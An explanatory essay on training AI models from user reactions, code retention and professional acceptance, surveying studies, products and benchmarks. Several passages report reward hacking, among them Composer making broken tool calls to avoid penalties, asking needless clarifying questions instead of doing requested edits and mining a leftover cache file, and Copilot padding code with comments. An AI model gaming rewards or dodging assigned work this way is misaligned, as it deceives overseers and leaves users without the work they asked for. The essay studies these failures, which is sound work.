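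The reader understood these customers correctly. One asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied that this was perfect and that they needed nothing else. The approval was sincere but uninformed, so it didn't meet a politeness filter's criteria for rejection.

Before any training, the reader accepted 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones. In some airline tasks the correct response was to refuse, which may explain the reversal. A customer who gets a refund against the rules will probably be more grateful than one the agent rightly turns down.

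After a month of learning from customers, the larger of the two models in this test completed 4% of its exam tasks, down from 23%. Runs that learned from the true outcome also fell, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The gap was clearest on the airline tasks, where the model ended at 2% when it learned from customers and 35% when it learned from the true outcome.

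Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. This figure overstates how well bad lessons predict a poor outcome, partly because it includes the runs that used the true outcome, which had no bad lessons and uniformly high scores. Without those runs, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

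The first night gives better evidence because every model started at about the same level. Among the 20 shop runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted any lessons.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the collapse rates and the 80% figure can't be used as estimates for real people. Kongsilp chose how often the shoppers would give up politely, then built the third reader after seeing how the second had failed on them. The third reader's labeling guide included an example almost identical to one of the shoppers' reactions. The customer-service test is more independent, because Kongsilp didn't design those customers.

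The shop task was also narrow. The model mostly learned to finish a purchase, and the products it bought matched the requests no better after training. A few bad lessons might do less harm to a larger model with a broader task.

### Dissatisfaction that doesn't reach the message

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could identify answers that disappointed users from the users' next messages. They used 107 conversations between real users and ChatGPT in which the users had marked the disappointing answers.

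The researchers scored each method by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a disappointing answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. About 18% of all the messages followed such an answer, so flagging at random would score about 18%. The best method that read only the user's message scored 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26% without special training.

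The best method scored almost as well, at 32%, when it was given only ChatGPT's answer, without the user's reaction. The dataset is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reaction seems to have added little for that method. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that users leave much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages.

Some methods worked better when they compared a message with the user's previous one. A sudden change in style can be a sign of dissatisfaction even when the message contains no complaint. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and, on seeing it, replied only "SHORTER". But this sign is unreliable, because people also change their style when they change the subject.

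### Judging whether a reaction is fair

A developer can also record whether the user was right. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team labeled about 536,000 exchanges between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

A language model gave each message one label for what the engineer expressed and another for whether that reaction was fair. For example, an engineer might complain that the assistant can't read a file, when another program on his computer has locked it. The complaint is negative but unfair, so the team would give it less weight or discard it. Another engineer might glance at a function and say it looks fine, without noticing that it never stops running. The instructions describe mistaken approval like this as dangerous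 and prohibit using it as a positive example.

The labeling model also had to treat unclear messages as neutral, so "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" did not count as approval of the test of Scenario A. Peng and colleagues made a riskier choice and counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. This gave them more positive examples, but some may have come from people still trying to get a usable answer.

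The Qwen team trained a model to produce work more like what engineers had approved of and less like what they had complained about. It solved 59.8% of the problems on a standard coding test, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the work equally. On a private test, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. These gains show that engineers' replies contain useful information, but they don't show how much the fairness labels contributed.

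The labeling model classified 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable, which seems too high to trust. Senior engineers are well placed to judge code, but the model was given only a shortened record of the assistant's work, so it could easily have missed the same bugs they did. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the reader accepted 34 conversations before it was trained, and a database of the true outcomes showed that 20 of them had failed.

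Even rare unfair complaints can matter if they all concern the same kind of answer. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels in 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, where a user had complained about a justified refusal. The correction raised the share of test cases in which the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%.

But on harmless requests, the corrected reward model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal in 72% of cases, down from 97%. Correcting only the unfair complaints about refusals seems to have made it favor refusals too much. The average over the two kinds of request still improved, from 63% to 81%.

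### Mouse movements and gaze

People also react without putting it into words. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected 1,336 question-and-answer sessions from 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers asked chatbots about topics they had chosen, and in 695 sessions they compared two answers side by side. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

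They used these records to calculate features such as how long each worker spent on each answer, how far into it she got, and which part she was reading at different times. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. The mouse followed the eyes fairly closely on long answers because people had to scroll.

Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze features raised accuracy to 64%. Without the gaze features it was 63%, and without the mouse features it was 61%. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they then tested the model on. When they used every feature, accuracy was 61%.

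They also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had an AI judge score the answers out of 10. Predictions from text improved the average score by 0.12, and predictions that used the mouse but not gaze improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam estimates were noisy. Training on the workers' own stated choices gained only 0.11, but that comparison isn't quite fair, since only the predictions came with a measure of confidence that the training method could use.

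### What a quick choice means

Response time is another cue that developers can collect with little effort. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) proposed using it to measure how strongly people prefer one option, since psychologists have found that people choose faster when their preference is strong.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model of this process. A person's leaning starts at zero and drifts toward the better answer at a speed equal to the gap between the two rewards, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She makes her choice when her leaning reaches ½ in one direction or −½ in the other. The resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but the model also predicts how long they take:

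| Reward gap | Share choosing the better answer | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

With only a few raters, a developer could not tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 8 by looking at their choices, because nearly everyone picks the same answer. The times differ by a factor of two. For small gaps the reverse is true, and the choices are more informative than the times. If we record each choice as ½ or −½, the two kinds of data combine neatly:

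$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

This model describes the time people take to decide, but a rater comparing two long answers spends most of her time reading. A quick choice could mean that one answer was obviously better, or that she didn't read either. Annotators who click at random are the fastest, so a developer who treated speed as a sign of strong preference would give the most weight to the least careful people. The problem should be smaller for pictures, which people can take in at a glance. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that adding response times clearly improved predictions of which images people preferred.

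*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of the problem by ranking each choice only against similar ones, such as other choices by the same annotator. A naturally fast reader then doesn't appear to have stronger preferences than a slow one. In simulations, the method matched a standard reward model with 61% to 83% as much data. But the response times were simulated too, and the test on language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times. The ranking also doesn't show which choices an annotator made without reading.

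Mouse data could help distinguish informed choices from uninformed ones. If a rater scrolled through both answers and then chose quickly, her preference was probably strong. If she chose quickly without scrolling past the first screen, the developer could discard the comparison.

### If people knew these cues counted

Reading patterns and response times resemble an index, which can be reliable even when it takes little effort to produce, because it is hard to fake. But these cues may seem hard to fake mainly because nobody is trying. The workers in the study by Chang and colleagues had agreed to the recording but had no reason to make one answer look better than the other.

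People with a reason to fake signs of attention could learn to do so. An annotator whose pay depended on appearing to read could scroll slowly through an answer while thinking about something else. On a public leaderboard, a company's supporter could use a script to move the pointer over the right answer for a plausible length of time. Gaze is harder to control for long, but a rater who has already decided what to choose can easily fake a fast or slow response.

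The model could weaken the cues even if users didn't change their behavior. People spend longer on answers they like, but also on answers that confuse them, so training on reading time could reward convoluted writing. Chang and colleagues saw no clear sign of this, and their models trained on mouse data wrote answers about 11% shorter than before. But they trained for only one round, and the farewells in Meta's experiment appeared under much heavier optimization.

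Privacy concerns make it hard to protect the cues by keeping them secret. Chang and colleagues stored no video and anonymized the workers before releasing the data, but they warn that their research could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. A website needs permission to turn on a camera but can track the mouse without the user noticing.

Asking for consent would probably do little damage to the data from ordinary private chats, where users gain nothing by faking their reactions. As with ratings, the bigger problem might be losing sensitive conversations, if the people having them refused. Some of them might agree if the model learned on their own device, as small models like Kongsilp's could, because their reactions would never have to leave the device.

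## Keeping the work: accepted code and surviving edits as rewards

Mouse movements show what someone did with an answer for a few seconds or minutes. A coding tool can follow its output for much longer by checking whether the code stays in the developer's files. GitHub and Cursor, which both sell coding tools, use this signal to judge their models, and Cursor also trains models on how developers react to the generated code.

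Keeping code can be a trustworthy signal in Spence's sense, because bad code will probably cause the developer problems later that good code won't. The prospect of those problems can affect her decision only if she knows the code is bad.

### From accepting to keeping

| Signal | What keeping bad code costs the developer by then | When the signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts a suggestion | A keystroke, and another to undo it | Within seconds |
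| She keeps its characters | Time spent testing and fixing it | Minutes or hours later |
| The edit is still in the codebase | Bugs, complaints, and repairs to whatever she has built on it | Days or months later |

The later signals are more informative mainly because bad code has had more time to fail. Suppose 70% of the edits a developer accepts are good. After an hour, 98% of the good edits and 90% of the bad ones remain, so 72% of the surviving edits are good. After a month, 90% of the good edits but only 40% of the bad ones remain, so 84% of the surviving edits are good.

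Later signals are also harder to trace to a cause. An acceptance refers to one suggestion, but a surviving change may come from a long run in which an agent made hundreds of decisions, and the developer may have rewritten parts of it since. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that tries to call a nonexistent tool and then makes many valid tool calls, so one reward for the whole run barely reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, sees how it changes the model's next move, and then trains the model to make the same move without the hint. This works for mistakes that Cursor can locate, but it doesn't reveal which decision led a developer to delete the code a week later.

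### GitHub's move beyond acceptance rate

GitHub originally optimized Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others, a five-line suggestion has only a 59% chance of being completely right. Offering the same code one line at a time would raise the acceptance rate without improving the model, and the developer would have to stop five times instead of once.

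*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) reports a test of this effect. The researchers trained a model to predict acceptance, using two weeks of logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who had accepted about a fifth of the suggestions they saw. They then took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible point, and found which fragment the model rated highest. When the code already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-rated fragment covered no more than the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token, such as the word "return". This bias toward short fragments may partly reflect which suggestions Copilot shows, since the model was trained only on those.

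Acceptance can also mislead because people often accept code and then rewrite it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) therefore counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user doesn't delete it and changes less than half of it. By that standard, users accepted 49.1% of suggestions. Rejection is ambiguous too, because a rejected suggestion can still help. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a suggestion with the wrong arguments may still remind a programmer of the function she was looking for.

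GitHub now also optimizes for *accepted-and-retained characters*, which counts how much of the accepted text stays in the code. It reports that a new model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, people kept about 7% more characters per accepted suggestion (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07), so most of the gain came from people accepting suggestions more often. The new model also responded 35% faster, which could have raised acceptance by itself, since a suggestion is more useful if it appears before the programmer has typed the line.

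Early versions of the new model wrote too many comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and says the training had favored longer completions too strongly. It added penalties for unnecessary comments. The post describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness but doesn't say that retained characters were among them, so the comments aren't evidence against that measure. But rewarding retained characters could easily encourage unnecessary comments too, because they do no immediate harm and deleting them takes effort.

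### Cursor's Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

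$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. At 60%, the expected reward is 0.35. A reward of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection sets the threshold at any chosen $t$.

The Cursor post doesn't explain why 25% might be the right threshold, but *When to Show a Suggestion?* offers a way to choose one. Suppose it takes a programmer $v$ seconds to read a suggestion, $w$ seconds to write the code herself and $e$ seconds to fix the suggestion if she accepts it. Leaving out any wait for the suggestion to appear, showing it saves her time on average if

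$$p > \frac{v}{w-e}$$

If reading takes 5 seconds, writing 30 and fixing 10, the threshold is 25%. A longer suggestion that would save more typing is worth showing at a lower chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, which should reduce the bias toward short ones.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people otherwise worked as before, they accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. For example, if they had been accepting 25 of every 100 suggestions and ignoring 75, they would now accept 25 of 79 and ignore 54.

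The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish this from a loss. In a retrospective test, the researchers behind *When to Show a Suggestion?* could have hidden 52.9% of Copilot's suggestions, of which users had rejected 91.3%. By those figures, the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%, although users would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had wanted. (The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula undercounts the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden.)

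### Training Composer on live users

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which can edit many files and run commands. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that most of the model's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. These sessions lack a real user, and a person is much harder to simulate than a computer, so Cursor also trains Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this training as a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle.

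In an A/B test of this method on Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' codebases 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. If the changes are relative and, for example, 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% did afterward. Faster responses may also have made users less irritable.

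GitHub and Cursor are reporting on products they sell, and neither has published the data behind these gains. Their accounts of what went wrong are probably more reliable, since companies have little reason to make up mistakes.

Cursor describes two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer made a broken tool call. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

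In the second, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. If an edit earns 1 when the user is happy with it and −1 when she isn't, an edit with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average. A question earns 0, so the model does better to ask, even when the request is clear. Composer's editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

Both hacks exploited a missing penalty. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but that is appropriate because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. A Composer user has asked for work, so a model that avoids it without a penalty is exploiting a loophole. Neither hack depended on users keeping bad code. In the first, Cursor discarded the failures before they could count against the model, and in the second there was no code to keep.

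### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating riskier for the model. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report". Composer 2.5's simulated training gives some support to the claim about simulations. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and the automated tests could not penalize it for recovering part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

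The two live hacks support the second half less strongly. Cursor noticed the missing edits by monitoring how often Composer edited, and the post doesn't mention user complaints in either case. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is the point in question.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back against its work on about half of their prompts. Developers committed (saved to the project's history) only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, and threw away most of the rest without rewriting it.

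But people can only object to what they notice. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 52% of 203 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The sample wasn't representative, and people may overstate how careful they are.

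If developers keep code without reading it, survival could be a misleading reward. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the agent's code survived in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer also wrote some. Yet the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared ones. A company that ranked these sessions by how much code people kept would put the group with more possible flaws first. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival could mean either better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The two groups may also have worked on different kinds of project, and the automatic scanner that counted the flaws can flag harmless code.

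Some defects stay hidden even after the code is in use. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic checks on about 300,000 commits that AI tools had written or helped to write, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 problems it could track, 22.7% were still there, though the study made no comparison with human code. Most of the problems the checks found were minor, such as unused variables, but some were real bugs. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, code from the agent Devin referred to a variable that didn't exist, which would crash the program whenever that part ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

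A reward that arrives within hours would have counted that edit as a success. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could have released about 200 new versions of its model before the bug was found. Cursor also wants its training data to come from the version it is training, or one very close to it, so it can't easily go back and penalize the edit. Waiting longer may not help much with minor problems. 21.3% of problems less than three months old remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. The two groups come from different commits, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers who fix such problems mostly do so early.

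People may also keep code they know is flawed because removing it is more work. If a defect will probably waste two hours of a developer's time but untangling the code from the rest of the program would take five, she has good reason to leave it. The code gets harder to remove as she builds on it, so after a while its persistence may show only that it is hard to take out. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

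Cursor's *Keep Rate* is vulnerable to all three problems. It measures the fraction of an agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals, according to Heule and Katz in *Continually improving our agent harness*. Cursor combines it with a language model that reads users' replies, and treats a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job. Alibaba's Qwen team labeled similar messages as neutral, which seems safer, since a developer who hasn't read the code will move on too.

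### How long AI-written code survives

Independent researchers have compared how long agents' code and human code last in public projects once a maintainer has accepted them, and their results disagree. For *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. When they counted each *pull request* (a proposed set of changes) equally, the agents' lines were 17% less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same project. The difference was not statistically significant when they counted each line equally.

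Rahman and colleagues use an example to show how much the results can depend on whether changes are counted by line or by pull request. In it, a project accepts 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatted code makes up 91% of the lines but comes from only 1% of the pull requests. A company that calculates a keep rate has to make the same choice, and if it counts by line, a few huge edits could determine which model looks better.

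*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Overall, agents' lines changed at an estimated 11% higher rate than humans' lines, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher). But agents' lines needed corrections such as bug fixes at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%).

An overall survival rate can easily hide a difference like this because bug fixes are a small share of all changes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. But by the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines had survived changes of every kind, compared with 65.6% of human lines, though the agents' lines were also newer on average.

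The 49% figure is uncertain, however. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the methods of five earlier studies to their own data, and found that Xia and Miller's result about corrections depended on how software classified changes as bug fixes. They also ran 88 versions of the survival analysis. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, which works with less supervision, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only 3 showed this once they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

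Developers also change code for reasons other than its quality, often to add a feature, and they may leave poor code alone because nobody uses it. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent history were better predictors than the code itself of whether an agent's code would change. Given one file that later changed and one that didn't, predictions based on size and history identified the changed file 78% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the code. A model rewarded when its code survives might therefore learn to put its work in files that rarely change, where it would last longer without being any better.

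A developer could reduce this problem by recording why code disappeared. Replacing code to fix a bug would count against the model, but building a new feature on it wouldn't. Xia and Miller found that agents' code tended to be replaced sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. If reviewers catch bad code before it enters the project, code that passes review deserves more credit than code nobody opened. A coding tool can often detect whether the developer looked at a change before committing it. It could also send a random sample of kept code to experts and use their verdicts to check the model without training on them.

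## What people say they value, what they pay for and what professionals accept

A developer who keeps bad code faces the consequences later, if at all, but someone who buys a product gives up the money at once. Economists have therefore compared what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

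Someone who says in a survey that she would pay $30 a month for a better chatbot doesn't have to pay it. She can therefore name a high figure to encourage the company to build the chatbot, or a low one to keep the price down. She may also answer sincerely without thinking about what else she would do with the money.

On average, people overstate how much they value things, but estimates of how much they overstate vary widely. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet pooled 174 estimates from 29 studies and found that hypothetical values were about three times as large as real ones, according to Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi. The exaggeration was greater when people named a price for giving something up than for getting it, and greater for public goods than for private ones.

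Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only studies that used the same method to measure both hypothetical and real values. In those 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that hypothetical values were about twice the real ones.

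These figures may be more consistent than they seem, because a few studies found very large ratios. If five studies found ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, for example, the median would be 1.35 and the mean 3.1.

The ratio of what people say they would pay to what they actually pay varies a great deal, so a survey can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose users would really pay $10 for model A and $12 for model B, but they overstate A's value by 35% and B's by 10%. The survey then puts A ahead, at $13.50 to $13.20. A constant exaggeration wouldn't matter much to a company comparing the two, since it would leave their order unchanged. Surveys can also predict a change in behavior that doesn't happen. X's users said they would click "like" on sensitive posts more often if their likes were private, but they didn't.

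### Bidding against a random price

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way of asking about price in which a truthful answer serves the participant best. She states the most she would pay for something, and the researcher then draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid, and otherwise buys nothing.

Suppose a month's use of a chatbot is worth $12 to her, and the price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $20. Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays. If she bids $16 and the price comes out at $15, she has to pay $15 for something worth $12. If she bids $8 and the price is $9, she misses a bargain. An honest bid of $12 avoids both mistakes, and at every other price it does as well as the dishonest one. Her average gain from a bid of $b$ is

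$$\int_0^b \frac{12-p}{20}\,dp = \frac{12b - b^2/2}{20}$$

This is highest at $b = 12$, where she gains $3.60 on average. At $8 or $16 she gains $3.20.

This makes the procedure *incentive-compatible*, but the incentive is weak for bids near the true value. A bid of $13 costs her only two and a half cents on average, so someone in a hurry has little reason to work out whether the chatbot is worth $12 or $13 to her. People may also mistake the procedure for an ordinary auction and bid low in the hope of paying less.

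A company could run this procedure in reverse to find out what its chatbot is worth to people who already use it. Each user would name the smallest payment she would accept to go without the chatbot for a month, and a computer would draw an offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she would get the money and lose access. Real money is especially useful here because people exaggerate more when they name a price for giving something up. The result would measure only the chatbot's advantage over her next-best option, because she could use a rival that month.

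An honest bid shows what someone expects to get from a product, and her expectation may be wrong.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested one such expectation in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Fortune reported that the 16 participants, all experienced software engineers, expected AI to make them faster. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut task time by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. METR (2026) reports in a follow-up that tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

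A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. A developer who believed AI had cut her time by 20% would have guessed the same task would take about 149 minutes without AI.

These developers were better placed to judge than most people who rate a chatbot, because they knew their projects well and had just finished the work. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so their approval was sincere and uninformed. They may have had another good reason to like the tools, such as less tiring work, but their estimates were about time.

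The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the newly recruited developers, they took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many of the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing from the data.

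### Refusing to work without AI

In the second experiment, METR paid developers $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing, provided they did about half of them without AI. A growing share of developers didn't want to take part on those terms. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI.

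Holding back even a few tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If she submits only the eight, METR measures a saving of 10%. The figures for the two longer tasks are plausible, since one developer described avoiding tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

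Turning down paid work means giving up income, unlike answering a survey, so it is good evidence that these developers sincerely wanted to use AI. It is weaker evidence of how much time AI saved them, since the developers in the first trial had sincerely believed in a saving that didn't exist. Some may also have refused because they had come to find working without AI unpleasant. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Refusing also cost them less than it would have before, because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour.

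METR concluded from interviews that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Task time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken.

Comparing two AI models avoids some of these problems. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI, and they couldn't hold back tasks because everyone was assigned the same one. But the pilot can't show how much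 either model helps compared with working without AI, which is what the developers had misjudged in 2025.

### Real prices and imagined clients

Several evaluations try to get closer to a real purchase or a real decision to accept work. In each, someone had money or work at stake at some point, but usually not when judging the AI's output.

| Evaluation | Who bears a real cost | Who judges the AI's work |
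|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | A company that paid freelancers for the original jobs | Automated tests, or a comparison with a manager's past decision |
| METR's merge study | Maintainers, who have to live with the code they merge in their normal work | The same maintainers, reviewing changes that will never enter the project |
| Remote Labor Index | Clients who paid professionals for the original projects | Evaluators imagining what a client would accept |
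| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI, if it relies on the output | Graders applying the standard for its employees |

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. It contains 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which freelancers earned $1 million in total. In some tasks the model writes the code, and tests check whether it works. In others it chooses between freelancers' proposals, and gets credit if it picks the one the hiring manager picked. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about a quarter of the coding tasks. Later that year OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about 80% on coding tasks.

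The prices give more weight to jobs that mattered more to the client. A model that completes nine $100 jobs and fails one worth $9,100 has a 90% success rate but earns only 9% of the money. Nobody paid for the AI's code, though, so the prices are evidence that the jobs were valuable but not that a client would have been happy with the result.

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR first examined this in 2025 with 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often passed the tests, but none of the passing work that METR inspected was ready to merge as is. In a larger study in March 2026, maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

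That estimate adjusts for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. If they accepted 34% of the AI changes, for example, METR would divide by 0.68 and count that as 50%.

Maintainers may have rejected so many changes that their own projects had accepted because standards had risen since, or because different maintainers disagree. The decision was also hypothetical, which may have made rejection easier, since maintainers weren't left with an unfixed bug as they would be after rejecting a real fix. Surveys about price tend to exaggerate approval, but a hypothetical review could understate it. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to reviewers' comments. They also dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

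### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

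The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025, and that Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8% by mid-2026. Progress has been even faster since then. Scale Labs lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in November 2026.

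Evaluators have to inspect the work closely because some of it looks much better than it is. One project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it and sincerely thanked GPT-5.5.

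An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety often made this kind of mistake. It opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators' overall acceptance rate for four earlier models, but it then greatly overrated two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
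| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

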